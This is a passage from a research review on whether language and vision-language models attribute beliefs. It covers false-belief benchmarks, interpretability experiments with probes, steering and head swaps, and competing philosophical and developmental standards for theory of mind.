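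An older result is harder to explain by wording. Prunty and colleagues ran a Director Task with a grid of 16 slots and told the models that the person was asking for an item they could see, without adding a question about the person's view. OpenAI's o3 chose the right object 97% of the time when no hidden object also fitted the description, but only 37% when one did. The models also did badly with a text version of the grid, so misreading the image wasn't the main cause. This looks like a real failure to act on what the other person can see, at least in a model from early 2025.

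A wrong answer on a false-belief test is easier to interpret if we also check whether the model noticed that the door was open or that the father couldn't see the shelf. But asking about this in the same conversation as the belief question could change the answer. Putting the check second may not help, because three GPT models in the study by Guo and colleagues chose the hidden block more often even when the question about the director's view came after the request. It is safer to ask in a separate conversation, or to run the belief question both with and without the check.

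Asking a model what a character is aware of can also make the model appear more capable. Guo and colleagues describe *SimpleToM*, a written test in which models say what a character is aware of and then predict what the character will do. Reminding models of their own answer to the awareness question changed their answers to the prediction question by 30 to 33 points, and GPT-4o predicted behaviour more accurately with this kind of help.

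### Does doing well on one task predict doing well on another?

Zhang and colleagues gave their nine models a second test, based on short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other; in others, one chases or follows the other; and in the rest, both drift at random. Each model saw 16 frames from a clip and described what was happening. Three language models then rated, from 0 to 5, how much intention the description attributed to the triangles. On the clips with coaxing, mocking or tricking, the models averaged 2.3, compared with a published average of 4.3 for adults.

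The models that did well on the triangles were not always the ones that did well on the Director Task. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored closest to adults on the triangles but never moved the right block unless it was first asked about the director's view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the right block 10 times out of 12 when first asked about that view, but scored only 1.25 on the triangles.

The overall correlation between the two tests is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.19, which would mean that a model's result on one test barely predicts its result on the other. But their Director Task measure is the gap between a model's score for reporting the view and its score for moving the block. Seven models never moved the right block, so the more accurately they reported the view, the larger their gap and the worse they look. If we use how often each model moved the right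 block after being asked about the view, the correlation with closeness to adults on the triangles is about +0.5. With nine models, neither figure is reliable.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, gave 37 older models two other tests, one about people's intentions in everyday scenes and one about how a group of cans looks to a doll, which is a level-2 question. The correlation between the scores was 0.03. But no model beat chance on the cans test, so differences in those scores are weak evidence of which models are better at it. Individual cases like Gemini 3.5 Flash are therefore a better reason than this correlation not to treat a pass on one test as evidence of theory of mind in general.

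Zhang and colleagues also showed four of the models the frames of the triangle videos in reverse order, without telling them, and the average intention score hardly changed (2.56 instead of 2.65). With only a single frame, the score was still 1.96. These models seem to have relied more on how the scene looked than on the order of events. The same problem could affect false-belief videos, where the answer depends on the order. In a Sally-Anne video, for example, Sally knows where the marble is if Anne moves it before Sally leaves.

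## What happens inside a model that passes

Two models can give the same answer to a Sally-Anne question for different reasons, and researchers can't identify those reasons from scores alone. With an open-weight model, they can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them and check whether the answer changes.

### Attention heads, probes and steering

Each layer of a model runs many attention operations in parallel, called attention heads. LLaVA-Next-Video, an open vision-language model, has 32 heads per layer. One head might link "she" to "Sally", while another finds the last place the story mentioned. For each position in the prompt, a head outputs a short list of numbers, which the layer adds to what the model has already computed there. The last position matters most because the model uses it to produce the first word of its answer.

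A probe tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information. Researchers run the model on examples labelled "correct" or "incorrect" and record one head's output, *x*, each time. A logistic probe then estimates the probability that an example is a correct one:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x*·θ + *b*)))

Training sets the weights θ and the constant *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for correct examples and close to 0 for incorrect ones. If the probe also classifies new examples accurately, the head's output contains information that distinguishes the two groups.

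The weights also give a direction, because adding a multiple of θ to *x* raises *p*. Steering adds this direction to the head's output while the model is answering:

new output = *x* + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push.

### Steering models on GridToM

Li and colleagues probed LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL on the 148 pairs of GridToM stories held out from the test. They trained a probe for each attention head on three quarters of this data and checked it on the rest. The early layers of LLaVA-Next-Video carried little of the relevant information, but from the middle layers onwards many heads separated correct from incorrect belief statements. Li and colleagues then steered the heads with the most accurate probes and ran the test again.

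The table shows the share of matched pairs in which each model got both items right (the joint score) and the share in which it got both wrong. The "both wrong" figures are calculated from the published scores, using the formula given earlier for GridToM.

| Test | Model | Both right, before and after steering | Both wrong, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, combined | LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.8% → 22.0% | 4.8% → 6.6% |
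| First-order, combined | Qwen2-VL | 23.6% → 31.2% | 0% → unclear |
| First-order, video-only | LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.4% → 16.4% | 1.4% → 10.8% |
| First-order, video-only | Qwen2-VL | 5.2% → 18.6% | 4.4% → 12.6% |
| Second-order, combined | LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.2% → 10.2% | 11.7% → 6.9% |
| Second-order, combined | Qwen2-VL | 15.4% → 24.2% | 13.3% → 2.5% |
| Second-order, video-only | LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.3% → 12.3% | 9.0% → 14.2% |
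| Second-order, video-only | Qwen2-VL | 2.1% → 19.5% | 13.0% → 21.4% |

Only one of the steered scores is above the 25% expected from independent guessing, but that comparison is less useful than it looks. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a story has a joint score near zero, so anything that makes its answers less consistent, including noise, will raise the score. Noise would raise the "both wrong" figure just as much, though.

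By this standard, steering helped in the combined condition. LLaVA-Next-Video got both first-order answers right in 22.0% of pairs and both wrong in 6.6%, so when its answer changed with the door, it usually changed in the right direction. It still gave the same answer to both versions in 71% of pairs. On second-order stories, Qwen2-VL improved more than its joint score reflects, because it almost stopped getting both answers wrong.

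The gains from video alone are much less convincing. On first-order stories, both steered models were right somewhat more often than wrong. On second-order stories, they got both answers wrong slightly more often than both right, so the large rise in their joint scores is not evidence of better second-order reasoning.

One of the published results must contain an error. Li and colleagues report that steering raised Qwen2-VL's true-belief score in the combined first-order test by 33.8 points to 60.4%, with a false-belief score of 97.4%. With those two scores, the joint score would have to be at least 57.8%, but the reported figure is 31.2%. Most likely, 33.8% was the new true-belief score rather than the gain, since that would fit the joint score exactly. The real gain would then be about seven points.

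### What did the probes detect?

The heads that Li and colleagues steered are relevant to belief only to the extent that the labels on the examples are. For the true-belief stories, the labels marked whether a statement such as "The white agent is now in the purple room" was correct. The yellow triangle sees everything in these stories, so its belief always matches reality. A head could therefore separate correct statements from incorrect ones by comparing them with the video, without representing what anyone believes.

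For the first-order false-belief stories, the correct examples used a video of what the yellow triangle could see, with everything beyond the shut door masked. The incorrect examples used the full video. A head could distinguish the two by detecting the mask. In the test, the model gets only the full video and has to work out what the yellow triangle missed. The researchers did that step themselves when they masked the videos, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model can do it.

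The second-order labels are closer to belief, because they mark whether a statement about what the yellow triangle believes is correct. Even so, a head might track the state of the door instead. Li and colleagues found that steering towards the yellow triangle's view helped more than steering towards the view of someone who sees everything. This suggests the choice of direction matters, but not that the direction represents a belief.

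### Information a model holds but doesn't use

A probe can also pick up information that plays no part in the model's answer. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) give an example from text in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They told language models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. In one model, a probe at the colour word distinguished the colour Anna believed from the real one with perfect accuracy.

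To find which part of the activity at the colour word controls the answer, Steele and colleagues then copied parts of it from one prompt into another. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality almost as strongly. So although the activity at the colour word carried information about whose colour it was, the part that determined the answer did not.

Two separate components, acting at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered according to belief or reality. Removing the belief component from an otherwise normal run cut one model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the belief component than a probe or steering alone can give. Strong enough steering can change an answer even along a direction that the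 model doesn't normally use.

### Better vision or better reasoning?

Liu and colleagues, from the same group as Li, developed a steering method called VisionToM, which adds two corrections to selected heads. They tested it on EgoToM, the set of questions about first-person videos.

- **The visual correction.** The researchers make tiny changes to the pixels, chosen to push the model into a wrong answer. They then subtract the heads' average output on the altered videos from their average output on the originals.
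- **The reasoning correction.** The video stays the same, and the researchers compare the heads' output for the right answer with their output for the wrong ones. Wrong answers can differ from the right one in many ways, so they sort them into clusters and train a small network to produce a correction for each cluster.

They learned these corrections from 30% of the questions and tested the models on the rest, which leaves about 235 belief questions. Guessing would score 25%.

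| Belief questions | No steering | Random direction | Visual correction | Reasoning correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B | 38.9% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 43.6% | 43.6% | 45.3% | 50.9% | 59.8% |

In the two smaller models, the visual correction by itself helped on belief questions no more than a random direction did. It did raise LLaVA-Next-Video's score on goal questions from 61.5% to 73.2%. Better use of the image therefore doesn't explain the smaller models' gains on belief questions. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the two corrections together added 16 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, so that model may have needed both.

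However, the "reasoning" correction may not improve reasoning about beliefs. It comes from the difference between right and wrong answer options, and if EgoToM's right answers are recognisable from their wording, which they may be, the correction could be helping the model recognise that wording. Running the steered model on the questions without the video would show how much of the gain comes from the wording.

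A transfer test counts against this explanation. Liu and colleagues applied the corrections learned on EgoToM to MMToM-QA, whose answer options have a different style. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's belief score from video alone rose from 47.0% to 64.3% (guessing would give 50%). Something useful carried over, but it could be a simple rule about opened and passed containers, which is enough to answer every belief question in MMToM-QA. Neither benchmark pairs false-belief items with proper true-belief controls, so we can't calculate a joint score like GridToM's.

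### The false photograph as a control

Researchers need a task that has the same structure as a false-belief test but involves no mind to find out whether a mechanism is specific to beliefs. Zaitchik's false-photograph task is a good candidate because the photograph, like Sally's belief, preserves an earlier state of the world after the world has changed.

Brain researchers use the same comparison. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Many psychologists take this as evidence that people have brain machinery specifically for thinking about minds. Alicia Callejas and colleagues later asked whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory.

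Idil Karen Sahin, Taylor Webb and Steven Frankland applied this control to language models in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, and repeated some of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B-it. Each task came in a version where the old information was out of date and one where it wasn't:

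- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she has gone or while she watches. Where would she go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Somebody photographs the truck before or after Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A short Python program makes a list called `a` and then sets `b = a.copy()` or `b = a`. It changes one item in `a` and asks for the same item in `b`. A copy keeps the old value, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` shows the new value.

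They also wrote belief and photograph stories about dyed hair and a library book.

### Swapping the output of one head

Rather than train a probe, Sahin and colleagues recorded a head's output on one prompt and put it in place of the same head's output on another. If the answer shifts, the head must carry something that affects it. They chose the prompts so that the direction of the shift shows what that is:

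| Prompt | Truck starts | Truck moves to | Does Alice see the move? | Where she will look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt they change | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue | Yes | Elm Avenue |
| Source 1 | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | No | Elm Avenue |
| Source 2 | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | Yes | Juniper Lane |

If copying a head's output from source 1 pushes the model towards "Juniper Lane", the head can't be carrying the answer, because the answer is Elm Avenue both in source 1 and in the prompt the model is reading. But it could be carrying a signal that Alice's information is out of date, which should make the model give the truck's old location in the prompt it is reading, Juniper Lane. If copying a head's output from source 2 pushes the model towards "Juniper Lane", the head carries the answer itself, because Alice sees the move both in source 2 and in that prompt.

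The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. If *J* and *E* are the logits for Juniper and Elm, the effect of a swap is:

(*J* − *E* after the swap) − (*J* − *E* before it)

The swaps revealed two largely separate groups of heads. The first, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, signals whether the belief is out of date. The second, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. When the two prompts differed in both respects, the sum of each head's two separate effects correlated at 0.98 with its combined effect. Gemma showed the same pattern.

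Sahin and colleagues then compared the heads that signal outdated information across the three tasks. The effects of swapping each head correlated at 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photograph and code, and 0.76 between belief and photograph. Most heads have very little effect in any of the tasks, so these correlations mainly reflect a small set of influential heads that all three tasks share. A few heads could still matter only for belief.

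Steering gave more direct evidence. For 22 of these heads, the researchers calculated the average difference in output between the outdated and up-to-date versions of each task. They scaled these differences to the same size and added each one, as a steering direction, to the heads' outputs while the model answered belief questions. The direction from the belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits, the one from the photographs by 23.2 and the one from code by 15.6. Adding the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

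This makes it unlikely that the model was only reproducing memorised Sally-Anne stories, because a program about lists doesn't resemble those stories. Other transfers were weaker. On photograph questions, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had only 23%, so the model doesn't handle the three tasks in exactly the same way.

### What the shared heads leave open

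In all the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is the first location mentioned, so these stories can't distinguish a signal meaning "use the earlier location" from one meaning "this information is out of date". Sahin and colleagues checked this with the code task and found that the heads still affected the answer when the answer's absolute position in the text stayed the same. However, the old value still came before the new one, so the heads could still be responding to relative order.

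A more helpful check asked about an item that hadn't changed, so there was no earlier or later value to choose between. The heads' output also differed between a copied list and a renamed one in this case, though the relationship was fairly weak. Stories that mention the truck's new location before the old one would test this more directly.

A large shift in logits also doesn't always change the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers subtracted the "out of date" signal partway through the model. On false-belief stories, this shifted the scores by 13.5 logits towards the truck's current location, but the model still answered 94.2% of questions correctly, about the same as with a random direction. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a larger effect on accuracy, which fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with a fall to 85.8% for a random direction.

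The biggest gap in this evidence is probably how the model infers that Alice's information is out of date. The swaps affected only the last position in the prompt, after the model had processed the whole story. A story in which Alice drives away and a program that calls `copy()` have almost nothing in common on the surface, so the model must process them differently before reaching a shared signal. Any step it uses to infer what Alice saw could be specific to people, and this experiment would not detect it.

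Steele and colleagues found evidence that the model infers an observer's belief from what the observer saw, but they did not find where in the model this happens. When they changed which event the observer saw, the model's answer about the observer's belief changed in 99% of cases. When the text simply stated the belief, adding information about what the observer saw made almost no difference to the answer.

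Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't exclude belief-specific mechanisms. They tested two models on text-only, first-order stories that follow three templates. Whether a mechanism that also handles photographs and code counts as theory of mind depends on what we require of a model that attributes beliefs.

The comparison with the brain is also loose. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues, in which activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflected what a person believed but not whether the belief was true. The first group of heads does nearly the opposite, so it isn't an obvious counterpart to that region.

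### Evidence for belief-specific heads

The clearest rival claim is in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an AI research system found "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a small language model, through experiments it designed and ran itself. Each prompt states someone's mistaken belief about a fact the model should know from its training, for example that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model has to say either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Switching off one head cut the model's accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34% but barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. Switching off three other heads mainly damaged its answers about the fact.

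That head clearly matters for reporting what James believes. But the experiment compares beliefs only with facts, so the head might be just as necessary for reporting a claim about the final from a brochure or a novel. James's belief is also written in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it from anything he saw.

Steele and colleagues' results show why the choice of comparison matters. Their belief component looked specific to belief when the only alternative was reality. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), compared belief with paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A component trained to control answers about one of these, belief included, also controlled answers about the others. The models had about three billion parameters, and the beliefs were again stated outright. In the first paper, models of that size couldn't reliably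 infer a belief from what someone saw.

Second-order belief questions may require an additional component. Steele and colleagues found that one 14-billion-parameter model used a separate component to select the answer to questions about what one person thinks another believes. A different model, however, stored the answers to these questions in the same way as the answers to first-order questions. They treat both results as preliminary because each comes from a single model.

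Other researchers have looked for units that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs, a comparison used in brain imaging. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used ten stories of each kind. Switching off the 1% of units most selective for false-belief stories hurt performance on written theory-of-mind tests no more than switching off random units did. Switching off units selected with arithmetic problems hurt performance more. Strong activity in a unit is therefore poor evidence that the model needs it.

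Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with about 100 new stories of each type. Across 20 language models, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores slightly more than removing control units. But it had a similar effect on a test of entity tracking, which involves following changes to objects and doesn't require reasoning about minds. This fits the idea that models rely heavily on general tracking mechanisms to answer belief questions.

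### From text to images

No published study seems to have compared beliefs and photographs inside a vision-language model as it processes images. Jamaa and colleagues included five such models, but reported only the models' results on mathematical tests.

The mechanism could well carry over from language models to vision-language models. *Gaze Heads* (2026) points out that modern vision-language models start as language models and then learn to take in images, so they may keep the heads that handle outdated information. It also shows that experiments on individual heads work with images, since redirecting the attention of fewer than 9% of a model's heads controlled which part of a picture it described.

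GridToM would be easy to adapt for the comparison. Researchers could replace the yellow triangle with a camera that photographs the white triangle before or after it changes rooms, and ask which room the photograph shows. They could then swap head outputs between the belief and camera videos. A head that affected answers about the yellow triangle but not about the photograph would be a much better candidate for a belief-specific mechanism than any found so far. The experiment would need an open-weight model that detects whether the door is open, which LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL showed no sign of doing from video alone.

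## Competing standards for saying that a model attributes beliefs

Researchers who accept the same experimental result can still disagree about what counts as attributing a belief. Suppose somebody ran the camera version of GridToM and found that a model uses the same attention heads for an outdated photograph as for an outdated belief. Some researchers would conclude that the model doesn't attribute beliefs. Others would say it does, as long as it correctly predicts what people will do.

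Three of the positions in this debate set different requirements for the model. The first is that it predicts people correctly, the second that it reaches its predictions in the right way, and the third that it acts on them. A fourth position is that the false-belief task is a poor measure of theory of mind even in people.

### Predicting people correctly

On the behaviour standard, a system attributes beliefs if it predicts people's behaviour as we do across well-controlled cases. Kosinski defends a version of this standard, citing Alan Turing's remark that we don't keep arguing about whether other people think. We judge that by what they say and do, and there is no obvious alternative.

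Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known philosophical version. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs. By similar reasoning, a model attributes beliefs to Sally if its answers about her reliably match the predictions we would make by taking the intentional stance toward her.

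The classic objection is John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker sits in a room and follows instructions for answering messages in Chinese. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person inside doesn't understand Chinese.

Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in this case but thinks the case is a misleading picture of a neural network. He asks readers to imagine replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room, whose operator follows instructions for doing exactly what the neuron did. None of the operators understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole replica would, and would have theory of mind too. If we built up such a replica from a single room, theory of mind would have to appear at some point. Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether today's language models have reached that point.

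The replica argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks no machine could have theory of mind. It gives weaker support to the behaviour standard, because the replica copies both the brain's behaviour and its inner workings. Someone who thinks theory of mind depends on those inner workings could accept that the replica has it and still deny that a language model does.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses the mirror test to raise a more practical objection. In that test, a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead is counted as recognising itself if it touches its forehead when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself.

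A defender of the behaviour standard can reply that more behavioural tests would show that the robot doesn't recognise itself, since it would also touch its forehead if we showed it a red dot on a wall. True-belief controls serve the same purpose in false-belief tests. But Hu and colleagues point out that we can't test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests a more modest position. It argues that our everyday practice of attributing mental states gives us some reason to attribute undemanding ones, such as knowledge and beliefs, to language models, though we should be more careful about consciousness. Further evidence can overturn this reason. If we treat theory of mind the same way, passing a well-controlled test creates a presumption that the model attributes beliefs, and finding that it used a shortcut removes that presumption. This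 seems more sensible than relying on behaviour alone, but it requires evidence about how the model works.

### Getting there in the right way

Hu and colleagues think tests should be about computation. Let *A* be what someone does and *M* the mental state that people infer from it. People use some process *f* to get from *A* to *M*, and a model uses some process *f*′ to get from *A* to its own answer, *M*′. A behaviour test asks whether *M*′ = *M*, and a computation test asks whether *f*′ = *f*. "The model has theory of mind" can then mean any of three things, each of which includes the one before:

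1. The model gives the same answers as people.
2. It reaches them by the same computation, whatever that is.
3. That computation is also theory-like, meaning that it uses a model of how mental states cause actions and works backwards from the action.

The Bayesian calculation about Charles and the fridge is an example of the third. In a Sally-Anne story, the solver can use the same kind of theory to predict where Sally will look from what she believes and wants.

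The best argument for this standard builds on Ullman's comparison with memorised times tables. If a program adds the right answer to its table whenever it gets one wrong, its score keeps rising, and we can predict that it will fail on the next new pair of numbers only if we know how it works. Hu and colleagues also think the distinction explains much of the disagreement over written tests. Most of the positive results show that models give the same answers as people, which is compatible with what the altered stories are meant to show, that models reach those answers differently.

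The computation standard is hard to apply because nobody knows what *f* is. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes three main accounts of how people understand minds. They may apply something like a scientific theory, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or use a specialised module in the brain. If people mostly imagine themselves in the other person's place, a model with an excellent theory of how beliefs cause actions would fail the standard just because it reasons differently from us.

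Hu and colleagues leave open which account is right. They suggest using existing psychological models as a target, and checking whether a language model infers and represents beliefs, desires and goals when it interprets behaviour. This allows a weaker standard that requires the language model to represent beliefs as causes of action, regardless of how people attribute beliefs.

A model that stores "basket" after reading about Sally, but uses it only to answer where she will look, would still fail this requirement. If the model represents her belief as a cause, it should also use that information to predict whether she will be surprised when she opens the basket and where she will send her brother to fetch the marble. It should also combine the information with her desires, predicting that she will stay away from the basket if she wants to avoid the marble.

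Hu and colleagues note that using pictures or video may avoid some problems with written stories. But a higher score on a fixed set of videos doesn't show how the model got its answers, so other evidence of that is still needed.

### Acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they don't test whether a model adapts to the person or system it is dealing with. They call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, which is the reward a model misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

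regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best response.

Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win adds one point, a loss subtracts one, and a draw leaves the score unchanged. Someone who notices that the opponent always plays rock should start playing paper.

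| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 |
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 |

Choosing at random gives a regret of 1.00 per round, so Llama played about as well as random choice even though it predicted the opponent almost perfectly. DeepSeek's reasoning model played very well but predicted badly. These results show that we can't assume a language model that can predict another player will use the prediction, as we assume a person would.

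The problem with this standard is that the simple program, which only records moves and rewards, has as much functional theory of mind in this game as the best language model. The opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on any belief, so there is no belief to attribute. Riemer and colleagues accept that their standard doesn't require an explicit model of anybody's mind, because they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. They also recommend richer games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and must work out what the others know. But a system could adapt well in many situations without attributing beliefs, so the standard is better for judging whether an assistant is useful than whether it attributes beliefs.

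Poor play can also have causes unrelated to reasoning about other minds. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to do, the model's regret was still 0.24 per round, almost three times that of the simple program. A model that plays badly even when given the right prediction has trouble choosing its own move. The Director Task is similarly ambiguous, since a model may choose the hidden block because it reads the request differently.

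Riemer and colleagues defend the word "broken" against the complaint that it is too strong, arguing that relying on prediction scores could be dangerously misleading when an AI system has the power to act. That is a fair warning about deployment, but it doesn't make the tests broken as tests of prediction. They also agree that prediction may be enough when a model only provides information for people to act on.

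*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap" and describes it as a deeper criticism of the benchmarks than leaked test questions or shortcuts. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents, which act in an environment instead of only answering questions.

### A poor measure even for people?

Very young children can show the opposite pattern, acting on what another person knows before they can pass a false-belief test. Bloom and German describe a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf and later asked a parent for help getting it. The children were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had not seen where it went.

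Bloom and German give two reasons for abandoning the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind, one of which is that there is more to theory of mind than passing it. Before they are two, children can pretend, understand other people's pretence and recognise what somebody is trying to do. Three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the task, yet Bloom and German point out that the two groups differ greatly in how they communicate and pretend, differences the task does not detect.

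Their other reason is that passing the task takes more than theory of mind. In the "screens task", a child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box and a basket. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts a second marble in a copy of the box and then moves it to a copy of the basket. Three-year-olds answer incorrectly when asked where the marble *behind* the screen is, although the question isn't about a belief or even a picture. They seem to have trouble setting aside what is in front of them.

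Not everyone accepts that this explains the change at about age four. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes a long dispute between empiricists, who think children acquire the concept of belief at that age, and nativists, who think younger children have the concept but can't cope with the task. Bloom and German note that simplified versions of the task lower the age of passing by only about six months to a year, a result empiricists can accept by dating the change slightly earlier.

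Studies of where infants look seemed to favour the nativists. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the best-known one, which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon published in 2005. Fifteen-month-olds watched an actor hide a toy, which then moved while she was away. They looked longer when she searched the toy's new location than when she searched where she had left it, as if they expected her to act on her false belief. Critics replied that the infants might be using something simpler than the concept of belief.

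Later attempts to build on such findings have mostly gone badly:

- Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no sign that 18-month-olds expected people to act on false beliefs. They suggest that infants this age may track whether someone knows something, without representing what the person wrongly believes.
- Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a study of whether toddlers look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. The team included two of the original researchers and tested 160 two-year-olds, but found no evidence that they anticipated the action.
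- Kaltefleiter (2022) reports a large replication in which children looked in the expected place more often than chance in one false-belief condition and less often than chance in the other.
- Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that the eye movements of 703 adults distinguished a person who knew something from one who didn't. Those of 521 toddlers did not do so as predicted. Baillargeon was one of the researchers.

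These results don't show that infants lack the concept of belief, because the methods may be too insensitive to detect it. But the looking studies are now only weak evidence that infants have the concept. Bloom and German's argument doesn't depend on those studies, since it was published five years before Onishi and Baillargeon's.

In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One is slow and flexible and handles beliefs of any kind. The other is fast but limited to tracking things like where a person last encountered an object. Their evidence came from studies of infants, adults and animals.

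The fast system matters here because a record of where Sally last saw the marble is enough to pass Sally-Anne. To test for more than such a record, we could use a ball that is red on one side and blue on the other. Sally sees a red ball roll behind a screen and a blue one roll out into a box, and doesn't realise they are the same ball. If she wants the red ball, she will look behind the screen. A solver that only records where she last saw each object will predict that she looks in the box.

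*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Kosinski's dilemma, in which we must either accept the tests and agree that models have theory of mind, or deny that they have it and reconsider the tests. The robot with the red-dot rule shows why we don't have to choose. Its passing the mirror test gives us no reason to doubt the test in children, who aren't following an engineer's rule. Similarly, a false-belief test can be good evidence about a four-year-old but poor evidence about a model trained on thousands of similar stories.

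### Results that would decide each claim

For each standard, the table gives examples of results that would support or count against the claim that a model attributes beliefs.

| Standard | Would satisfy it | Would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model answers as people do on matched pairs that look nothing like published tests | It makes the same mistake across a whole class of cases that people find easy |
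| Process | Changing the model's internal record of Sally's belief changes every prediction that should depend on it | Its answers come from a rule that ignores what Sally perceived, such as naming the first location |
| Use | Without any prompting, it tells Sally that the marble has moved only if she missed the move | It predicts where she will look but treats her the same either way, although it acts correctly when told what she believes |
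| Broader measure than false belief | It succeeds on varied tasks about belief, knowledge and ignorance, with controls for memory, language and vision | It fails all of these but passes equally demanding tasks that involve no mind, such as the false photograph |

Kosinski would object to the last column because no number of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as no number of white swans can prove that there are no black ones. That is true if the claim is only that a model can sometimes attribute beliefs. But the behaviour standard is about predicting people reliably, and consistent failure on ordinary cases counts against that.

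Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, argue that no single task should be taken to show that a model attributes beliefs. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as researchers do when studying animals, and using tasks with an entirely new structure, not just new names and objects.

### If people use shortcuts too

Adults probably don't reason carefully about Sally's mind every time they hear her story. They may use a fast system, a simple rule or the same general reasoning they would use about an outdated photograph. It would be unfair to count any of these against a model but not against a person.

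Using a general mechanism is different from taking a shortcut, though. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* found heads that signal outdated information in beliefs, photographs and code alike. Solving the task requires working out whether Sally's information is out of date, so the answer is still about her belief even if a general mechanism produces it. Similarly, someone who counts money the same way they count sheep can still count money. The finding counts against the stronger claim that the model has machinery used only for reasoning about minds, but none of the four standards requires such machinery.

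A shortcut such as "name the first location" leaves out what Sally perceived. If people also relied on it, their answers would be no better evidence of belief attribution than the model's. On the computation standard, the model would then match people in the second of Hu and colleagues' three senses, but not the third. This seems a good reason to care less about whether a model resembles people and more about whether it represents beliefs.

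The most important comparison is probably how people and models perform when the shortcut fails. Hu and colleagues cite evidence from Strachan and colleagues that people also do worse on altered stories like the one with the transparent container, but that language models do much worse than people. This suggests that people often have another way to reach the answer. If a model has only the shortcut, then the shortcut fully explains its success, whereas a person may use it only to save effort.

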